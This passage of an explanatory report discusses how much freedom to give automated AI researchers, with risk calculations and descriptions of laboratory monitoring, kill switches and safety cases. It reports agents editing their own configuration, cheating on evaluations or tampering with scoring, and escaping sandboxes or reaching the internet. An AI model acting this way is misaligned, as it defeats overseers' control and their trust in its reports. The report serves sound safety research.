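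Ecoffet and colleagues proposed using two simulations, a simple one for training and a more accurate one to stand in for the real world. For POET, researchers could make the second simulation by changing some physical constants or rebuilding the obstacle courses in a more realistic physics program. This would be quick and cheap, but agents that coped with the second simulation might still fail in reality.

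Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the gap between simulation and reality was closing rapidly, but they were discussing robotics and did not report a test of agents from an open-ended search. For automated researchers, a similar test is whether a method found on one model works on another. Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both tested this, with mixed results, but people had set their agents' goals.

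### Agency and AI-made knowledge

Hughes and colleagues base their proposals on the idea that people and AI systems build on one another's discoveries. They look for safeguards wherever knowledge is created or passed on, including when AI systems create it, when people try to understand it, and when people guide what comes next.

A system with agency can act on a discovery before anyone has reviewed it. Hughes and colleagues suggest adapting methods from reinforcement learning, including penalties for unnecessary changes to an agent's surroundings. Such penalties might suit an automated researcher's use of computers and networks. It is less clear how to apply them to the research itself, since a discovery is valuable partly for the changes it makes possible.

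Hughes and colleagues want AI systems to explain their results, or even be designed to teach, so that people can keep up with the knowledge these systems produce. They consider this necessary for usefulness as well as safety, because people cannot do much with a discovery they don't understand. Institutions also have to keep up, and may need to change rules quickly after a discovery. Hughes and colleagues compare the danger to flash crashes, in which automated trades can trigger more automated trades and send prices plunging within minutes.

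Hughes and colleagues also warn that systems that are safe on their own may behave badly together. Because nobody can predict every such problem, they want the combined system of people and AI to learn from failures and become safer. They propose these research directions but do not test any of them.

### Safeguards that change with the system

Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system can outgrow safeguards that people set only once. They propose overseers that learn alongside the system and may themselves be open-ended. This could help with unfamiliar results, but people would have to check that the overseer stayed reliable as it changed.

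They suggest keeping a search for new behaviours safe by limiting it to those close to behaviours already known to be safe. But a behaviour close to a safe one can still be dangerous. In the drone example, the medium-weight, fast drone is safe but only one change away from a forbidden one.

They also suggest limiting how much more complex each result can be than the last, so that people can follow the changes. But with a limit of 5% per step, complexity could still grow more than elevenfold in 50 steps. A limit on total complexity would prevent this, but it would also eventually stop the search from producing more complex results.

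Traceability means being able to work out how a system produced a particular result. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to the agent's own configuration file. People did not notice the change in its behaviour until two weeks later. Finding the cause of such a change requires a record of each modification, and preferably a way to rerun the agent without that modification.

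Reruns of an agent's work can agree with one another and still not reproduce what originally happened. In a test reported in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), researchers restored saved copies of agents' runs. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 situations tested, but differed from the original run in 9 of them under one condition and 20 under another. The differences disappeared when the researchers also restored the exact state of the random-number generator.

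Some systems do not keep the information needed for an exact rerun. *AgentGA* (2026) describes an evolutionary search by coding agents that cannot be replayed from a random seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random choices. By contrast, *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a test of self-improving agents in the game Minecraft, records the seeds and can give each file a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. Its main comparison uses five agent seeds in the same game world. This separates the effect of an agent's experience from luck more reliably than a single run, but testing in one world cannot show how the agents would behave in others.

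Sheth and colleagues also want safety tests to continue throughout a system's life and become harder as it becomes more capable. If the tests keep changing, though, it is hard to tell whether a worse score means a less safe system or a harder test. Keeping some questions the same would help, as long as the system did not learn the answers. DoppelVet is a partial example of continual testing because it tests every update, but researchers have used it on agents with ordinary tasks.

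### Does safety have to come first?

The two position papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Hughes and colleagues call open-endedness essential for artificial superhuman intelligence, but they also say that nobody should aim to build a powerful open-ended system that has the safety problems they describe. Sheth and colleagues say that safety must precede the deployment of open-ended agents, but they do not want to restrict open-ended research broadly. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a summary from one author's institute, says that safety research must advance alongside capabilities, which is close to what Hughes and colleagues recommend.

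Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness is essential to superhuman intelligence because a system better than any human at a wide range of tasks would have to keep making discoveries that are new to people. They think training on a fixed collection of data is unlikely to produce this ability. They also expect that people will need such discoveries to manage the risks of superhuman AI. Even if they are right, this does not show that every useful automated researcher has to be open-ended.

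Sheth and colleagues argue that safety, speed and novelty conflict, so that improving any two must make the third worse. Their evidence includes OpenClaw, whose public library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that a system can grow faster than people make it secure, but it does not prove that the conflict is unavoidable. A more accurate monitor that needed no more compute could improve safety without slowing the search or making its results less novel.

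Sheth and colleagues also question whether groups of agents will develop cooperative behaviour without outside control, as some researchers expect. They argue that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a longer or less restricted one, and that groups can amplify mistakes. They accept that open-ended search can make models more robust by finding unusual ways to attack them, but say that the same search can produce failures nobody has tested for.

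The remaining disagreement is about how much safety work can wait until a system exists. Hughes and colleagues think solutions may depend on a system's design, and some problems will be solvable only once they appear. Waiting is reasonable when people can notice a failure and reverse it, as when a search drifts into useless theorems, but it is much riskier when the failure could be a published recipe for a biological weapon, which people could not take back.

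## Deciding how much freedom to grant

An organisation can decide separately whether people or the automated researcher will choose the question, the method, the measure of success, and the time, tools and access allowed. It can start with people making all four choices, then hand over one at a time and see what changes. This also produces comparisons of research with and without a particular freedom, which published experiments mostly lack.

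### Four questions to ask

Before handing over a choice, the organisation works through four questions in order.

1. Can people test the results without contested judgement? If experts would disagree about whether the work had succeeded, the organisation has to set aside expert time to judge it, or keep the choice.
2. Can people undo a mistake? They can delete a badly trained model, but they cannot take back a published recipe for a weapon. If a mistake would be permanent, they keep the choice or remove the access that would make it permanent.
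3. Can reviewers keep up? If not, the organisation limits the agents' output to what reviewers can check.
4. What evidence would justify more freedom, or less? People write this down before the work starts, because otherwise an impressive result can seem like reason enough to relax the limits.

A weak test is tolerable if people can undo the mistakes it misses, and a permanent mistake is less dangerous if a good test would catch it first. People should keep any decision that could lead to a permanent mistake no test would reveal. The overall safety assessment is one of these decisions, for the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give, so people should make it even when agents run most of the experiments behind it.

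### Working through the four choices

Time, tools and access come first because they largely determine which mistakes people can undo. People can discard almost anything an agent does in a sealed environment, but an agent with access to the open web can publish its results. Some research questions need live data, outside software or rented machines. But web access made no detectable difference to Chen and colleagues' agents once they had a literature survey, so an organisation should ask for a specific reason before granting it. Reviewers can also keep up with an agent's use of tools more easily than with its ideas, because software can record or block each action.

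The next decision is how to measure success, because the measure determines whether anyone can test the results. Letting agents design it makes sense when no existing score captures what matters, but people then have to judge the measure itself, which they can do if there are only a few. One agent proposes a measure, people examine and fix it, and only then do other agents try to raise the score. The same agent should not both set the measure and supply the evidence.

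The case for letting agents choose their own research questions is strong in theory but has no experimental support. Agents might look for results that nobody would think of, but experts often disagree about whether a question was worth asking. Agents that never run out of questions can also overwhelm their reviewers. Most poor questions waste only time and money, but a hazardous finding does harm that may be irreversible. A reasonable compromise is for agents to propose questions and people to choose among them.

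The method is the easiest choice to leave to automated researchers. As long as people set the measure, they can use scores to tell good methods from bad ones, discard the failures, and review only the few methods the organisation might use. The main drawback is that agents that design their own training methods are also more likely to make side discoveries.

| Choice | Evidence for widening it | Sign of too much freedom | Sign of too little |
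|---|---|---|---|
| Time, tools and access | Agents told to break out of the environment repeatedly fail | An agent tries to get around a barrier | Agents often stop for lack of something people would have approved |
| Measure of success | Agents' measures predict outcomes that people already trust | Scores rise but independent tests do not | Agents reach the top score and the problem persists in use |
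| Question | Experts who don't know the source rate agents' questions as highly as people's | Nobody can explain why the programme is studying something | People keep choosing variations on old work |
| Method | Winning methods also work on new data and larger models | Winning methods fail there, or monitors find more cheating | Agents never beat published methods |

A narrower limit need not be permanent. OpenAI, for example, restored limited access to its long-running model once it had better tests and monitoring.

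### One programme in three versions

Suppose an AI company wants its next model to be less sycophantic. Its agents work in a sealed environment with a fixed budget, and the company varies only the other three choices.

When everything is fixed, people also write the training method, and the agents adjust its settings and run it. Benchmarks test the results, people can delete failed models, and reviewers have little to read. This suits a company whose agents are new and untested. The remedy will probably be poor, since Chen and colleagues' agents did much worse on sycophancy when limited to one familiar kind of training. The company would know it had been too strict if agents elsewhere did much better on the same benchmarks.

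When agents are free to choose the method, people still choose sycophancy as the problem and select the benchmarks, but agents can invent ways to reduce sycophancy. Benchmark scores mostly determine which methods win. Mistakes are reversible until the company uses a winning method on a model it plans to release, so people should examine the method closely at that point. They should narrow the agents' freedom if winning methods keep failing a hidden test or make the model refuse harmless requests.

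If agents can also choose the question and metric, they decide which alignment failure to study and how to measure it. They might find that sycophancy matters less than a problem that nobody has named and no benchmark covers. However, experts may disagree about whether the new failure matters and whether the agents' test captures it, and reviewers have to settle both points before they can interpret a score. A wasted project would do no lasting harm, but releasing a dangerous model because agents had looked for serious failures and reported none would be a permanent mistake.

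The company could get much of the benefit by splitting the work. Some agents would spend a few days proposing failures, each with example transcripts and a test. People would choose one failure and finalise its test, and a separate team of agents would then look for a remedy. To help with the handover, Chen and colleagues suggest developing a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test that the model could not easily recognise as a test.

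The drawback is that people may reject the unpromising ideas that Lehman and Stanley think a search should keep. The company could set aside a small part of its budget for questions its staff would not have picked, and compare the results with those of projects that people chose. Until such comparisons exist, freedom of method is the best default for this programme, because its benefit is the best supported and it leaves people with a usable test.

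### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how safe a freedom has to be before it is worth granting. All the numbers in it are invented. Let V be the value of the extra freedom, C the cost of a serious failure, and Δp the amount by which the freedom raises the chance of one. The freedom pays on average only if

Δp × C < V

If V is 10 units and C is 10,000, Δp has to be below 10/10,000, or 0.1%. If review stops a share s of the added failures before they do any harm, the condition becomes

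Δp × (1 − s) × C < V

When review stops four failures in five, s is 0.8 and the limit rises to 0.5%.

| Situation | Added chance of failure below which the freedom pays |
|---|---|
| No review | 0.1% |
| Review stops four failures in five | 0.5% |
| The same review, at a cost of 4 units | 0.3% |
| No review, but people can undo most of the damage, so a failure costs 100 units | 10% |

In this example, making a failure reversible raises the limit much more than review does, which is a good reason to decide on access first.

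A freedom can also do more harm than good without causing extra failures. Suppose the chance of a failure is 0.5% for both narrow and open-ended projects, but review stops 80% of failures in narrow work and only 50% in open-ended work. The chance of a harmful failure then rises from 0.1% to 0.25%. That increase adds 15 units of expected harm, more than the 10 units the freedom is worth.

Averages may be the wrong guide when a failure would be catastrophic. A company that ran 100 projects, each with an added 0.1% chance of serious failure, would break even on average but would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. If a failure could kill people, the company should set a much lower limit on the added risk.

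### Why cheating rates do not give the answer

It is tempting to use a measured cheating rate for Δp. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 2.4% of attempts, which is 24 times the 0.1% limit. But most of those cases were resubmissions of an unchanged model, which harmed nobody. For cheating to cause a serious failure, an agent has to cheat, nobody must stop it, and the result has to affect something important:

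P(failure through cheating) = P(cheating) × P(nobody stops it | cheating) × P(serious harm | nobody stops it)

If the cheating rate is 2.4%, the product of the last two probabilities would have to be below about 4% to keep the total under 0.1%. If the rate is 30.5%, as Huang and colleagues found on broader tasks, the product would have to be below about 0.3%. Neither experiment measured those two probabilities.

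A cheating rate measured in one group of agents may not apply to another. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that an agent more intent on its reward could fit its methods to the hidden tests, report only favourable runs or tamper with the scoring. A cheating rate also leaves out honest mistakes and dangerous discoveries, either of which could cause a serious failure.

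Measuring the probability of a serious failure directly would take far too long. To be 95% confident that it was below 0.1%, an organisation would have to observe about 3,000 comparable projects without a failure. Showing that freedom had added less than 0.1 percentage points to the probability would require still more projects, because the organisation would also need a comparison group of projects without that freedom.

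The calculation is more useful when people first work out how small the added risk would have to be to justify granting more freedom, and then ask whether they have good reason to believe it is that small. If their answer is mostly a guess, they can limit the damage from a failure by restricting the automated researcher's access, or start with a project where little can go wrong.

### Safeguards and what they cost

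Agents now cost so little to run that this expense barely limits what they do. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent uses about $4 of language-model computing an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they pay human researchers. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, the same as 6.4 hours of a researcher's time. This excludes the computing power for training the target models. An organisation should therefore set the agents' budget according to how many hours its reviewers have, although it will miss whatever the agents would have found with more time.

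Requiring agents to write down a method before they see its results keeps their reasoning honest, but it also makes the method slower to change. In Chen and colleagues' system, approval applied only to the exact code that a monitor had read, so any edited code needed new approval before the evaluator would score it. The fixed workflow similarly held back Wen and colleagues' agents. An organisation can avoid most of this loss of flexibility by letting agents run small experiments freely and requiring a written plan only for the experiment whose result will count.

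Hidden tests reveal methods that work only on the problem the agents practised on. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best method from the experiment with nine agents reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. People have to build each hidden test, keep it away from the agents and replace it when it becomes too easy for the models.

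A hidden test also becomes less reliable each time people use it to choose between methods. If 20 useless methods each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

For this reason, it helps to keep one test out of the selection entirely. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, but did not use the Petri tests to select anything.

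A stopping point is a time or event at which work pauses until a person approves the next stage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule for when monitors report that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping points will sometimes interrupt good work, but scheduled ones could also improve research. A reviewer halfway through Kirgis and colleagues' projects, for example, could have told the agents to try a new approach with the money they had left.

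Having people choose the research direction takes their time and may exclude ideas that no person would have had. The measured loss is small so far, because Chen and colleagues' agents did about equally well with and without a human starting idea. But those ideas concerned methods for dealing with failures that people had already chosen, so the result does not show how much is lost when people choose the question.

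The overhead of monitoring and isolation is easier to estimate. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use to produce output. The company also said tighter security in its research environments had caused significant costs and delays.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that after the company imposed further restrictions on its Astra model in August, the processors allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%. The restrictions could still have greatly set back research, because the other experiments were not necessarily as valuable. The shift also matters for safety, since restricting one project may move computing power to another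 with weaker controls.

### What laboratories do now

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI, its staff still choose what to study and which findings to follow up, and make the final decisions about whether to scale up, stop or release a system. High-level planning makes up a very small share of what its research agents write.

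The agents still often need help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People therefore have a lot to supervise, even though they choose the tasks.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal way to decide whether training should continue. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make a safety case as rigorous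 for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes a proposed review in which someone from another team writes a dissenting report. The report looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to take the dissent seriously.

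OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so they would not by themselves cover an automated researcher running on an already trained model. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI introduced a wider control in November, which requires every research job in which agents use a model to be linked to an approved safety case.

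A central service called Control Room enforces this. Each job receives an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks that the job still has permission to continue. If a person or monitor withdraws permission, all models stop giving the job output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software denies all requests. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only after a person or monitor decides to stop the job. OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many false alarms have stopped work.

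Detection is therefore as important as the switch. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in. A replay is an easier test than a new attack, because the company already knew what had happened. Better evidence comes from a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

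IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the incident still led OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. By November the company had decided to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to escape the research environment, and it accepts that its requirements slow releases.

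Outside assessors have begun to check some of these claims. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether models have tried to do so, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access is less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

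Most of these measures concern access, monitoring and stopping. OpenAI says humans currently control its research priorities, but it has set no clear standard for what evidence would justify handing that control to agents. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it may have to set one soon.

### The cost of delay

Strict limits are also risky, because they could delay safety research until it is too late to protect anyone. In *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith calls automating alignment research the most important application of AI to AI safety. When Anthropic announced the results of Chen and colleagues, it said that safety research needs automation to keep pace with AI that increasingly builds itself. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* raises the question of how alignment work can progress in proportion to work on general capabilities.

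Alignment research may be especially likely to fall behind. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capabilities research could be easier to automate because developers can measure success objectively, such as by revenue, and can try again after a failure.

The break-even calculation can include the risk of waiting. Suppose a freedom would bring safety work forward by m months, and each month without that work carries a probability r of the same serious failure. The value of the freedom then rises by m × r × C. In the invented example, saving one month when r is 0.05% adds 5 units and raises the limit on the added risk from 0.1% to 0.15%. If r is 1%, saving that month adds 100 units and raises the limit to 1.1%. Two people who agree about how dangerous the agents are can therefore reach different decisions about how much freedom to grant if their estimates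 of r differ.

This argument supports only those freedoms that speed up safety research. There is reasonably good evidence that letting automated researchers choose their methods does this, but none yet that letting them choose their questions does. The benefit also shrinks if the project makes a side discovery that other laboratories would not soon have made themselves.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, such as mathematical proof. He suggests doing a huge amount of that work and using it to help automate the rest safely. This favours letting agents choose their methods now and waiting before letting them choose their own questions. The commenter's worry applies to the waiting period, when capabilities research might advance much faster.

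An organisation can reduce the conflict by treating safety research differently from work on more capable models. When OpenAI moved its research into more secure environments, it prioritised safety and alignment work, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it said was independent of any safety incidents. Slowing the development of more capable models gives safety researchers more time, as long as their own experiments can continue.

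A company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. OpenAI said its pause had set it back against competitors and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. InfoCom's 1 December report, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), describes OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before any of their models crossed a limit, and the criteria for the lowest limit would focus on whether people could still monitor the models.

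The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because the data come from the company's internal code.
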